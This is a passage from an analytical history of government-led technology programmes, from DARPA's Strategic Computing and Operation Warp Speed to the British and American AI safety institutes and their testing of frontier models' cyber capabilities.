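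Kahn, Cooper and most of the programme's other founders had left by the end of 1985, and Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management system on it. Federal budget cuts reduced its 1986 funding to $104 million, from the $150 million originally planned. Among other savings, Carnegie Mellon University got one research vehicle instead of the five it had proposed.

Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, did not believe in the plan. He compared it to swimming against a current and preferred to wait for a promising wave and ride it. He thought parallel computing was such a wave and AI was not. By 1989 he had cut his office's spending on AI and robotics from $47 million to less than $31 million. DARPA gradually replaced the goal of machine intelligence with a computing speed of a trillion operations per second, and let Strategic Computing end in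 June 1993 with almost no public notice.

DARPA's support for hardware helped prove that computers with thousands of processors could work, but these machines were very difficult to program. In 1993 federal auditors criticised the agency for neglecting software and for buying mainly from two suppliers, Intel and Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy the next year.

Roland and Shiman think a plan like this could work for Apollo because its components existed or were within reach, so managers could spend more on whichever one fell behind. But Strategic Computing depended on components that nobody had invented. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, also suggests that many of the goals were premature. If so, better management would have saved money and frustration but would not have produced a thinking machine by 1993.

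### Britain's Alvey Programme

Japan had invited Britain to join the Fifth Generation project. A group of British officials, academics and business people visited Japan in October 1981 and decided it would be better to copy the approach than to join. The government then asked a committee under John Alvey, a technology director at British Telecom, to design a national programme, which ran from 1984 to 1990. It covered chips, software engineering, AI and how people interact with computers, so it depended less on a single idea than the Japanese project did.

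The planned budget was about £350 million, with £200 million to come from the government and the rest from industry. The government paid all of a university's costs but only half of a company's. A project normally had to involve several companies, often with a university partner, and the work had to be "pre-competitive", meaning far enough from a finished product that rivals would be willing to share it.

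Requiring companies to pay half the cost of a project was a useful test of whether they believed in it. But under the pre-competitive rule, public support stopped when the expensive work of designing, making and selling a product began. Alvey had no government buyer like the US Air Force, which had bought chips for the Minuteman missile, so each company had to find the remaining money and its first customers itself.

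In their official evaluation of the Alvey programme, published in 1991, teams at the universities of Sussex and Manchester found that the programme had produced good research and taught companies and universities to work together, but had not met its larger aim of making Britain's information technology industry more competitive. For example, ICL, the country's main computer maker, was negotiating with the Japanese company Fujitsu in 1981 to secure its survival, and in 1990 Fujitsu bought 80 per cent of it. Alvey could hardly have prevented the sale on its own, since ICL's difficulties went well beyond research.

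### SEMATECH

Fourteen American chip makers founded SEMATECH in 1987 to improve manufacturing, after Japanese companies had overtaken them in memory chips. This was a much narrower goal than machine intelligence, and factories could measure the results. The federal government contributed about $100 million a year through DARPA, and the members put in a similar amount.

SEMATECH first worked on production methods that its members could share, but the members were competitors and had good reason to keep their best methods to themselves. SEMATECH soon moved towards helping American suppliers of chip-making equipment, because every member bought such equipment and would gain if it improved. Federal funding ended in 1996.

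The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow tested how SEMATECH affected its members' research spending by comparing them with other American chip companies before and after 1987. They reasoned that members' total spending should rise if SEMATECH made them pay for useful research that each would otherwise have left to the others, and fall if it mainly let them share work they had been duplicating. They found a fall of about $300 million a year.

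The members may have done as much useful research while spending less, because sharing can get more out of each dollar. But if sharing saved them that much, they had a strong reason to pay for SEMATECH themselves, which weakens the case for a public subsidy. The consortium did continue without federal money. The estimate is uncertain because the companies that joined were mostly large and may have differed from non-members in ways that affected their budgets.

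American chip makers regained the lead in world sales in the early 1990s, and supporters gave SEMATECH some of the credit. But demand had also shifted towards microprocessors, where Intel was strong, and South Korean companies had begun to undercut Japan in memory chips, so it is hard to say how much SEMATECH contributed to the recovery.

### Ten years on one technical approach

The Fifth Generation project shows most clearly what can go wrong when a government commits early to one approach. In 1982, its planners had to predict which programming language, kind of hardware and theory of intelligence would matter in 1992. They were partly right about parallel hardware, which became standard in the 2000s once manufacturers could no longer make single processors much faster. But they expected the need for it too early, and their machines had to compete with ordinary processors when those were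 improving most quickly.

The fixed plan did let ICOT and several manufacturers design hardware, an operating system and applications to fit together, which DARPA failed to achieve. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Wolfgang Bibel (1992) praised the project for showing that logic could serve as one framework for designing both machines and software. The close fit would have been a great strength if the foundation had been right, but it was wrong, so all the parts lost their value together.

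DARPA's Stephen Squires, who managed the work on parallel computers, used a method that depended less on guessing correctly. He gave many designs a little money each, and more only to those that worked and could be scaled up. When budgets fell, he could drop the weaker designs without stopping the rest. But managers using this method can choose only among ideas they are willing to fund. Strategic Computing largely discounted neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by people and later became the basis of modern AI. After DARPA cancelled Martin's vehicle, Carnegie Mellon used neural networks in one that drove at up to 62 miles an hour.

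If Japan or the United States had started a ten-year project devoted entirely to neural networks in 1982, it might have disappointed just as badly, because the computers and data of the time were far too limited for anything like today's systems. The more practical lesson is to decide in advance when to review the basic approach and what evidence would be enough to change it.

### A rival that was weaker than it looked

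Officials in Washington had some reason to worry about Japan. Its companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips within about a decade, and the ministry behind the Fifth Generation project had a strong record. But the project was small. IBM spent about ¥370 billion on research in 1982, nearly seven times what Ishikawa reports for the project's whole ten years. Strategic Computing, the American response and supposedly an attempt to catch up, cost more than twice as much as the Fifth Generation project.

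The fear was still very useful to people who wanted more money for computing. Roland and Shiman describe the Japanese project as both a threat and a way for researchers to extract funds from the government. Kahn already thought that American computer science needed more support, and Japan gave Congress a reason to agree. Bibel regarded Alvey, the European Community's ESPRIT programme and the American industrial consortium MCC as direct consequences of the Fifth Generation project.

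As with Germany's atomic bomb, the people who started the race could not have known how it would turn out. But outsiders could have followed Japan's progress from year to year much more easily than Germany's, because the Japanese project published its aims, invited foreign researchers and reported its results. By Roland and Shiman's account, America's lead in AI and software grew during the decade, and some supporters of Strategic Computing later accepted that Japan had been heading in the wrong direction before the United States responded.

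### Were trained people the real return?

Defenders of all these programmes reply to critics that the lasting benefits were skilled people, shared tools and ideas that others could use later, and that these matter much more than missed targets.

For Japan, the evidence on training is mostly the opinion of people who knew the project well. Bibel wrote that hundreds of young researchers had learned the latest methods through ICOT's links with companies. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* also suggests that staff took valuable research experience back to their employers. *Report on FGCS Project* questions whether manufacturers ever fully supported the project, but predicts that they would rely heavily on its people once they needed parallel systems. The *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* says the organisers invited foreign scientists who had "cooperated and encouraged" the work, so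 their views are informed but hardly neutral. They were also writing in 1992, when they could only predict what the trainees would do later.

The American evidence is more concrete. DARPA estimated in 1988 that Strategic Computing had helped produce 100 doctorates and 120 master's degrees in computer science, although some of those students would surely have found other funding. DARPA also continued to support MOSIS, a service it had started earlier to manufacture chips designed by university researchers. This let the researchers test ideas that only large companies could have tried before. Roland and Shiman rate this kind of shared infrastructure among the programme's greatest successes.

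Several later uses can also be traced to Strategic Computing. Speech recognition moved into military and commercial products. Carnegie Mellon kept developing its vehicles, and by the mid-1990s was running one, a Honda Accord, from an ordinary notebook computer. A planning program called DART helped organise transport for the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART was worth more than everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI, but they do not show how anyone reached that figure, so the claim is better evidence that DART was useful than of how much it saved.

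The money DARPA spent on AI might have achieved more elsewhere. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Jonathan Bowen points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding while DARPA was spending heavily on AI, and wonders what might have happened if DARPA had backed networking instead. DARPA had built the leading computer network of the 1970s, but its managers left networking out of its Strategic Computing programme until the late 1980s, by which time the National Science Foundation had taken the lead.

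## 1990–2021: the human genome and the Covid-19 vaccines

The Human Genome Project and the American Covid-19 vaccine programme both had goals that outsiders could check, unlike much of the AI work of the 1980s. Both also worked alongside private companies that could do much of the job themselves. One company became the genome project's rival, whereas the vaccine programme paid companies to take risks they would not have taken alone, or not as quickly.

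### A public project and a private rival

Sequencing a genome means finding the order of the chemical bases (written A, C, G and T) in an organism's DNA. The human genome has about 3 billion bases. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 under the federal Department of Energy and National Institutes of Health (NIH). The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), part of NIH, later ran NIH's share of the project. According to NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), officials told Congress that the work would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and take until the end of 2005.

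Twenty centres in six countries sequenced the genome. According to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*, biologists had been deeply sceptical of projects on this scale, partly because they did not test a hypothesis. The agencies set aside 3 to 5 per cent of their genome budgets to study the ethical, legal and social effects of the results.

In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust, the charity that led the British part, gathered about 50 scientists and administrators in Bermuda. *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* recounts that they agreed to release raw data immediately and not to seek patents. Centres had to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours, whereas the earlier American policy had allowed six months. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, notes that a centre that held data back could expect this to count against it when it next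 applied for a grant.

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, later called Celera Genomics, that would sequence the human genome within three years and sell access to a database. It planned to release data every three months. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* reports that when scientists on the public project objected, Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never". Sceptics of the public project could now argue that industry would do the job better, but according to *The Bermuda Triangle*, its supporters answered that scientists around the world were already using its data.

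The public project brought its finishing date forward to 2003 and promised a rough draft even sooner. It also asked for more money, but the Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* shows no surge in US funding, which rose by 80 per cent in the five years before 1998, to $304 million, and by 44 per cent in the five years after. The bigger change was that the centres stopped aiming for a near-perfect sequence from the start and tried to cover most of the genome quickly, leaving the gaps for later.

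On 26 June 2000 President Clinton announced that both teams had completed a first version. The White House's *President Clinton Announces the Completion of the First Survey* (2000) congratulated both public and private scientists. The public draft still had about 150,000 gaps. Celera stopped sequencing in 2001, after the two teams had published their drafts. The public project continued until April 2003, when fewer than 400 gaps remained, and cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Competition probably produced a usable draft earlier, but Celera had little reason to perfect its sequence when the public project was about to release one for free.

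### What Celera's restrictions cost

Between 2001 and 2003 Celera restricted the use of its data on genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research, but anyone developing a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, although they knew the public project would soon release data on the same genes.

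Williams used this episode to test whether such restrictions hold back later research. Of 27,882 known genes, Celera had sequenced 1,682 first. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each of these genes to a human trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3.0 per cent of Celera's genes and 5.4 per cent of the others.

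That comparison could mislead, because the public project had deliberately started with some genes of known medical value, such as the one behind Huntington's disease. Williams therefore also followed each gene from year to year. In simplified form, the equation is:

papers on a gene in one year = gene effect + year effect + β × (1 if only Celera had sequenced it, otherwise 0)

The gene and year effects serve the same purpose as the cluster and year effects in the study of OSRD and patents, so β measures the effect of Celera's control. That effect was about 0.11 fewer papers per gene per year, a reduction equal to 45 per cent of the average.

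A third test used only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and the number of earlier papers on a gene did not predict which group it fell into. New papers on the two groups soon appeared at similar rates, but researchers continued to know less about how genes in the second group affect health. The results are consistent with one extra year of restriction causing a permanent loss of a year's research.

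Taking the tests together, Williams estimates that Celera's control reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent. The estimate doesn't capture Celera's overall effect, because the company's arrival may have sped up the sequencing of the entire genome. Williams suggests that paying Celera a lump sum to open its data might have kept the benefit of competition without the loss of later research and development. The finding applies only to Celera's licences, not to gene patents in general. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that gene patents had on average no important effect on later work.

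### Two leaders and six vaccines

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to deliver 300 million doses of a safe and effective Covid-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. Developing a new vaccine usually takes ten years or more. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues report in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* that many informed observers thought the goal impossible.

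The planners copied the Manhattan Project, including its pairing of a scientist with a general. Moncef Slaoui, who had run vaccine development at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, took charge of the science, and General Gustave Perna, an Army logistics specialist, took charge of operations. They could make most decisions without asking permission and coordinate work across agencies. According to the Institute for Progress's *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023), the programme's board could make decisions without White House clearance, and its team reported to Jared Kushner, a senior adviser who answered directly to President Trump.

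Each vaccine had its own team of specialists from government and industry. Every agency except the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, had to inform the team's leader before contacting the manufacturer. The programme also stationed officials and military officers in factories to report problems as they arose.

The money went mainly through a small agency, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which Congress created in 2006 to prepare for epidemics and biological attacks. Gross and Sampat suggest that larger agencies such as NIH, with established routines for reviewing proposals, may find it harder to change direction quickly. BARDA could already fund late-stage trials and factories, and it could pay companies large sums in advance.

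Warp Speed backed two vaccines based on each of three technologies. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines give the body's cells temporary instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus. Viral-vector vaccines use a different, harmless virus to carry such instructions. Protein vaccines contain the piece itself, plus an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

| Company | Technology | Federal commitments by March 2021 ($ billion) | First US authorisation |
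|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, with BioNTech | mRNA | 6.0 | December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 5.3 | December 2020 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | 2.1 | February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca, with Oxford University | Viral vector | 1.3 | None |
| Novavax | Protein | 1.6 | July 2022 |
| Sanofi, with GSK | Protein | 1.8 | None |

The sums come from GAO's audit of pandemic contracts. Those for Pfizer and Moderna are minimums because the audit did not examine all their contracts. BARDA also supported a Merck vaccine, which the company abandoned in January 2021 because it did not work well enough.

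### Why six were better than one

Suppose each of six vaccines has a 30 per cent chance of success, and the failure of one has no bearing on the others. All six fail only if each of them does, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%

But vaccines on the same technology can fail for the same reason. If the two vaccines in each pair always succeed or fail together, the government really has three chances:

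1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

If all six vaccines used the same technology and succeeded or failed together, the chance that at least one worked would still be only 30 per cent, however much the government spent. A second vaccine using the same technology helps protect against a company's mistakes, but less against a flaw in the technology.

D'Souza and colleagues illustrate this with a more detailed model of 20 vaccines then in development. In the model, the four most promising vaccines each had a 28.8 per cent chance of success, which would have meant a 74.3 per cent chance of at least one success if their outcomes were independent. Because three of them used the same traditional method, the chance was only 63.1 per cent. Replacing one of those three with an mRNA vaccine raised it to 65.8 per cent, even though the mRNA vaccine had only a 21.6 per cent chance of working.

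Drug companies may not produce this variety on their own. Each has a reason to choose the most promising method, so too many may pursue it and too few may pursue less certain ones. A public buyer can consider all the methods together. Four of the six Warp Speed vaccines won authorisation, including both mRNA vaccines. No mRNA vaccine had been licensed before.

Some economists wanted the government to spend far more, $70 billion on 15 to 20 vaccines. In the model, the best set of six has a 74.5 per cent chance of at least one success, and the full list of 20 has an 87.3 per cent chance. If a working vaccine was worth $1 trillion to the country, the extra 12.8 percentage points were worth $128 billion. The $1 trillion figure is low compared with forecasts of $16 trillion in total harm. The case for more vaccines was therefore strong in theory, but factories, equipment and trial volunteers were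 also scarce, and extra money could not have produced them all at once.

The government could have saved money by trying the vaccines one after another, but if each attempt took a year, the fourth vaccine would not have been ready until the fourth year. The pandemic was costing the United States an estimated $26 billion a day, so a single day's losses exceeded most estimates of Warp Speed's total cost. The case for paying for several attempts at once would be much weaker for a problem that did not get worse every week.

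### Development money and purchase orders

Warp Speed combined "push" funding, which pays for an attempt whether or not it works, with "pull" funding, which pays for a result. All six companies signed advance purchase agreements, a form of pull funding. Only Pfizer refused push funding at the start.

Pfizer's first deal was worth about $2 billion for 100 million doses, which the American government had to buy only if the FDA authorised the vaccine. Pfizer therefore carried the risk that its research would fail. It was large enough to do so, and its partner BioNTech, which had designed the vaccine, received development money from the German government. Moderna was much smaller and had never brought a product to market, so it needed the American government to pay for trials and factories. The other companies' purchase agreements committed the American government to buy doses even if their vaccines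 were never authorised.

Accounts differ on which companies received development money. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) lists Moderna, Janssen and Sanofi as recipients but treats AstraZeneca and Novavax as sellers of doses only. D'Souza and colleagues count push funding for all five of these companies, but not for Pfizer. GAO recorded a $126 million award for AstraZeneca's development work, which supports the broader count for that company.

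D'Souza and colleagues use a simple example to show why a government might want both kinds of funding. Imagine two companies that must each spend $1 billion on a vaccine, one with a 50 per cent chance of success and the other with 10 per cent. The second will take part only if success pays at least $10 billion, because it expects to collect the money one time in ten. If the government offers the same prize to both, its expected bill is:

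(0.5 + 0.1) × $10 billion = $6 billion

Paying both companies' costs directly would take only $2 billion, but a company with its costs covered may exaggerate them or pursue a pet project that it does not expect to work. One proposed compromise is for the government to cover about 85 per cent of the costs and make the rest depend on success. Unlike a research grant, payment per dose also gives a company a reason to solve the dull problems of mass production.

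By March 2021 the government had ordered 1.2 billion doses, enough for nearly twice the country's population. It bought too many because it ordered before anyone knew which vaccines would work.

### Other transaction agreements in practice

By March 2021, the federal government had committed $20.5 billion to vaccine development and manufacturing, including $8.9 billion through seven "other transaction agreements", which are contracts exempt from most federal purchasing rules. Officials awarded six of the seven in response to a pandemic solicitation, with a median time of 54 days from solicitation to award.

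The type of agreement cannot fully explain that speed. In an earlier GAO sample, 11 Defense Department agreements of the same kind took a median of nearly ten months, slightly longer than the nine months for a separate group of standard weapons contracts. The emergency and the shortcuts it brought probably mattered more. Officials added vaccine work to existing agreements, and lower-ranking managers approved awards. The Defense Department notified the relevant congressional committees within a week after each award, instead of at least 30 days before it.

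Some companies also started work before their terms were complete, much as OSRD's contractors had under letters of intent. The Army made awards to Sanofi, Novavax and AstraZeneca before settling terms such as the total cost or the scope of clinical trials, and finalised them two to five months later. But Moderna's $5.3 billion came through standard procurement contracts, so the normal rules did not prevent a large and urgent purchase.

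The Army signed most of the agreements because the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lacked both the legal power to use them for production and enough experienced contracting staff. HHS's partnership with the Defense Department worked only because the Defense Department could supply that authority and staff.

The public could not easily see where the money went. The federal database listed $7.2 billion as going to one firm that managed groups of contractors for the Defense Department, but that firm had passed nearly all of it to five drug companies. Agencies also failed to correctly label at least $1.6 billion of agreements as pandemic spending. GAO made 14 recommendations on reporting and oversight, and the agencies accepted 11.

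### Factories before approval

A drug company normally waits for approval before it builds much production capacity, because a factory for a failed vaccine may be worthless. Warp Speed paid companies to prepare factories and make doses during the trials. The Manhattan Project had similarly built plants for several of its five methods of making bomb material before anyone knew which would succeed. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that having the vaccine capacity three months sooner was worth $390 billion to the United States.

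BARDA also reserved space in existing factories through awards worth nearly $900 million to two long-standing partners. Citeline's *How BARDA Locked Up COVID-19 Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity For Operation Warp Speed* explains that BARDA held no competition for the awards because it feared private customers would take the space first. The Army Corps of Engineers helped expand plants, and the State Department sped up visas for technicians. Officials used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of others, to obtain equipment such as tubing and bioreactors.

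The FDA similarly shortened the regulatory steps. It let companies overlap testing phases that usually run in sequence, and it reviewed results between the second and third phases in about three weeks, a step that can take up to six months.

The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later (Congressional Research Service, 2020). The first Americans outside the trials received doses on 14 December, seven months after Warp Speed began and eleven months after Chinese researchers published the virus's genetic sequence. Moderna had started its first human trial in March, so Warp Speed joined work already under way.

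Estimates of the total cost vary widely. The Institute for Progress puts it at about $13 billion, most official accounts at $18 billion, and some of the officials involved at $26 billion to $30 billion. GAO's figure of $20.5 billion is the most useful for vaccines because it has a clear date and scope. BARDA's pandemic contracts came to $26.5 billion, but about a quarter of that was for purposes other than vaccines, which may explain part of the difference between the estimates.

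D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that the vaccines prevented 235,000 deaths and 1.6 million hospital admissions in the United States in their first ten months. Not all of this was due to Warp Speed, since Pfizer would probably have finished its vaccine without the American order, though perhaps with fewer doses ready. The programme deserves more credit for Moderna's vaccine, for early manufacturing and for having alternatives if Pfizer had failed.

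### Decades of earlier research

Warp Speed built on existing science. Researchers had been working on mRNA medicines since the late 1980s, and public money had supported much of the work on coronaviruses and on delivering mRNA into cells. Scientists had also learned how to stabilise the spike protein, the part of the virus that the body learns to recognise after vaccination. DARPA had funded work to show that vaccines of this general type could be developed quickly in an outbreak.

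During the Second World War, an American commission developed a licensed influenza vaccine in less than two years, building on a decade of research. Crash programmes against anthrax and other less familiar diseases failed because scientists knew too little about them. Slaoui and Matt Hepburn, who led Warp Speed's vaccine work, said their strategy was to choose existing candidates and compress the later steps.

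### Suspended checks

Arnold (2022), who interviewed senior officials involved in the response, argues that Warp Speed moved quickly by suspending normal checks on spending and scientific advice. For example, the body Congress had set up to coordinate the response to biological threats had no formal role. One defence official told Arnold that the usual method was to consult until everybody agreed, and clearly preferred the faster decisions under Slaoui and Perna.

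The suspended checks mainly covered contracting and advice, not whether the vaccines worked. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that vaccine development followed traditional practices with some adaptations, such as overlapping trial phases. The FDA also stayed outside the product teams' chain of command and still required large final trials. These findings address concerns about safety better than concerns about money. Arnold accepts that flexible agreements were probably appropriate in the emergency but warns against making them routine. He thinks the government should design faster forms of oversight before the next crisis.

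### Public risk and private reward

Taxpayers paid for early research, trials and factories, while companies kept the products. Senator Kilgore had the same dispute with OSRD over patents. *Some Operation Warp Speed 3rd-party contracts lack consumer protections, HHS release shows*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that a $1 billion agreement for 100 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine lacked the usual protections against price-gouging.

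Defenders can reply that the public got a bargain. The government paid at most about $40 for a course of vaccine and gave it to people free. One conservative estimate put the worldwide social value of early production capacity at $5,800 per course. Tougher terms might have driven companies away or led to months of negotiation.

Although the public got a bargain, officials may not have obtained the best available terms. Pfizer had a good claim to its profits because it had risked its own money. Where the government paid for a company's trials and factory, the company had a weaker claim, and the government could reasonably have asked for a lower price on later orders or the right to license the vaccine to other manufacturers.

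### Tests, treatments and vaccinations

Warp Speed had a much narrower scope than OSRD. It concentrated on vaccines, while treatments and tests received less money and weaker coordination. Gross and Sampat point out that no American body gathered the most important questions about masks, school closures and transmission, assigned researchers to them and turned the answers into advice. Scientists ran many overlapping trials of one drug, hydroxychloroquine.

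The concentration on vaccines was defensible, since they offered the surest way out of the emergency. Other programmes achieved more than this criticism suggests. NIH set up shared trials that compared several treatments with a single control group, and its testing programme helped bring more than 840 million tests to market. The virus soon changed enough to make the antibody treatments less effective. Warp Speed had also decided not to develop vaccines designed to resist new variants, to avoid delaying the first doses.

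The weakest part was giving people the vaccine. Officials had talked of vaccinating 20 million people by the end of December 2020, but only about 3 million had received a dose by then. The programme had bought syringes and rehearsed deliveries, but it left most of the work of vaccinating people to states and a fragmented health system, and Congress did not approve substantial money for that work until late December. The vaccine had to reach the entire population through thousands of clinics and pharmacies, whereas military officers could distribute OSRD's devices to their own forces. Manufacturing was also slow, and companies had delivered only 63 million doses by the end of January.

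### Britain's Vaccine Taskforce

Britain set up its Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 under Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who reported directly to the prime minister. Its small team of industry specialists and officials ordered 357 million doses of seven vaccines, based on four technologies, for a population of about 67 million. Like Warp Speed, but with a smaller budget, it chose vaccines early and accepted that some orders would be wasted. Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the United States, and gave the first dose on 8 December. Its national health service could invite people in order of age and risk. Britain had more trouble keeping its manufacturing capacity. The government cancelled an order from Valneva, which had been preparing to make its vaccine in Scotland, and in 2022 a private company bought the national vaccine manufacturing centre that public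 money had helped to build near Oxford.

### After the emergency

The American partnership did not last either. Slaoui left in early 2021, and the new administration dropped the name. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) records that the two departments then dissolved the partnership and passed its work to HHS. An outside assessment in March 2021 had found that the department's procurement office was understaffed and had outdated policies. D'Souza and colleagues write that the later effort was slow to respond to new variants. The United States still had companies that could design and make mRNA vaccines, but it no longer had the group of officials who had managed them as a single programme.

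## 2023–2026: public AI institutes and public computing

Britain modelled its first frontier AI body on its Vaccine Taskforce. In April 2023 the government promised an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. In June it announced technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). It said he would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and that the taskforce would have the same agility and delegated authority as the vaccine team.

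The institute was bound to have a harder relationship with industry than the government had with vaccine makers, who wanted its business. AI companies already had plenty of customers, and no law required them to let British officials examine their models.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

In June 2023 the department that housed the taskforce had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar. He had paused a doctorate to join and had three years' experience in the field. Eleven weeks later, the newly renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its researchers had over 50 years of experience between them. Total years of experience is a crude measure of expertise, but the department had clearly gone from one researcher to a working team in one summer.

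The taskforce hired some researchers from companies and non-profit safety groups and borrowed others, as OSRD had done. Its research director, Yarin Gal, kept a post at Oxford. A small non-profit seconded two people, and outside organisations helped design the tests, including ARC Evals, which had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. The civil servant in charge, Ollie Ilott, had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team, and Hogarth praised his "General Groves" energy. But the taskforce had far less freedom than Groves because it remained under normal Treasury spending controls and conflict-of-interest rules. The prime minister's support therefore probably did more to speed up its work than any legal exemption.

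In November 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. By spring 2024 its technical team had grown to more than 30 researchers, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report*. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It now has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), which is nearly two years' funding at the existing rate.

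Staff below the most senior posts can earn up to £145,000. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and that some described the job as a "tour of duty". In 1962 the Bell report recommended higher pay and more challenging work to keep experts in government. The institute cannot match company pay, so it relies heavily on the appeal of the work. Staff who treat the job as a tour of duty eventually leave, so the institute has to keep recruiting.

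Getting access to models took much longer than hiring people. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the taskforce deep access to their models by September 2023. The institute's first published results came from tests in April 2024, a year after the government announced the budget, and covered models that were already publicly available. In June 2024, Anthropic said that the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

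### The smaller American centre

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, which lost its central computing team in the 1950s. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024. One of its first senior recruits was Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had advised the British taskforce. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

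| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | April 2023 | November 2023 |
| First budget | £100 million | Up to $10 million |
| First known test before a model's release | By June 2024 | Autumn 2024, jointly with Britain |
| Top of the ordinary pay range | £145,000 (about $195,000) in 2026 | $195,200 on the general federal scale in 2025 |
| Annual budget in 2026 | £66 million (about $88 million) | About $10 million |

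The American institute signed access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and took part in its first pre-release test that autumn, about a year after it was announced. Britain had taken about 14 months to reach its first test, with far more money. The comparison slightly favours the American team, whose British partners had already done such a test, but funding does not seem to have determined how soon either country began testing.

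An institute's budget limits how much testing it can do. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, the American centre's whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The two countries have similar pay limits, so the American centre's main disadvantage is probably the number of people it can afford rather than the pay it can offer each of them.

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) urge the United States to fund the centre properly and make it the lead agency on AI risks. They expect voluntary cooperation to weaken as companies have more to lose from openness, and want officials to plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case it does. They also oppose burdensome regulation, and argue that a government that understands the models can write narrower rules. The US government has other leverage over the companies,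 including the pre-release access arrangements of 2026, but it still needs people who can interpret what it receives.

### Testing a model the public could not use

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and published its findings six days later.

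The AI Security Institute had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Breaking into it takes 32 steps, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The evaluation gave the government its own evidence about the model's capabilities. Anthropic had a commercial interest in claiming that the model was alarmingly capable, because that also made it look impressive.

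The simulated network was small and weakly defended, so the result was little guide to how well-protected targets would fare. The institute therefore built harder tests with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could get them to do.

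The title of Kovacs (2026), *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, points to a practical problem for the testers. A test that every new model passes can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. The institute therefore has to keep building new tests, which needs the same scarce staff who run the existing ones.

### What the institute needs from companies

Each company decides whether the institute gets access to a model before release, how long it has to test it, and whether it can turn off the safeguards. The institute has no regulatory power, so it cannot demand this access or delay a release because of what it finds. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it reports them to the developers, who try to fix them.

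The Star reports that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained, but the institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Companies may well describe their methods in general terms but withhold the details, in which case the institute would still struggle to explain why a model behaves as it does.

Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, are easier to examine because a government with enough hardware can test them without the developer's help once the weights are public. However, it cannot recall a model if the results are alarming. In July 2026 the British and American bodies jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

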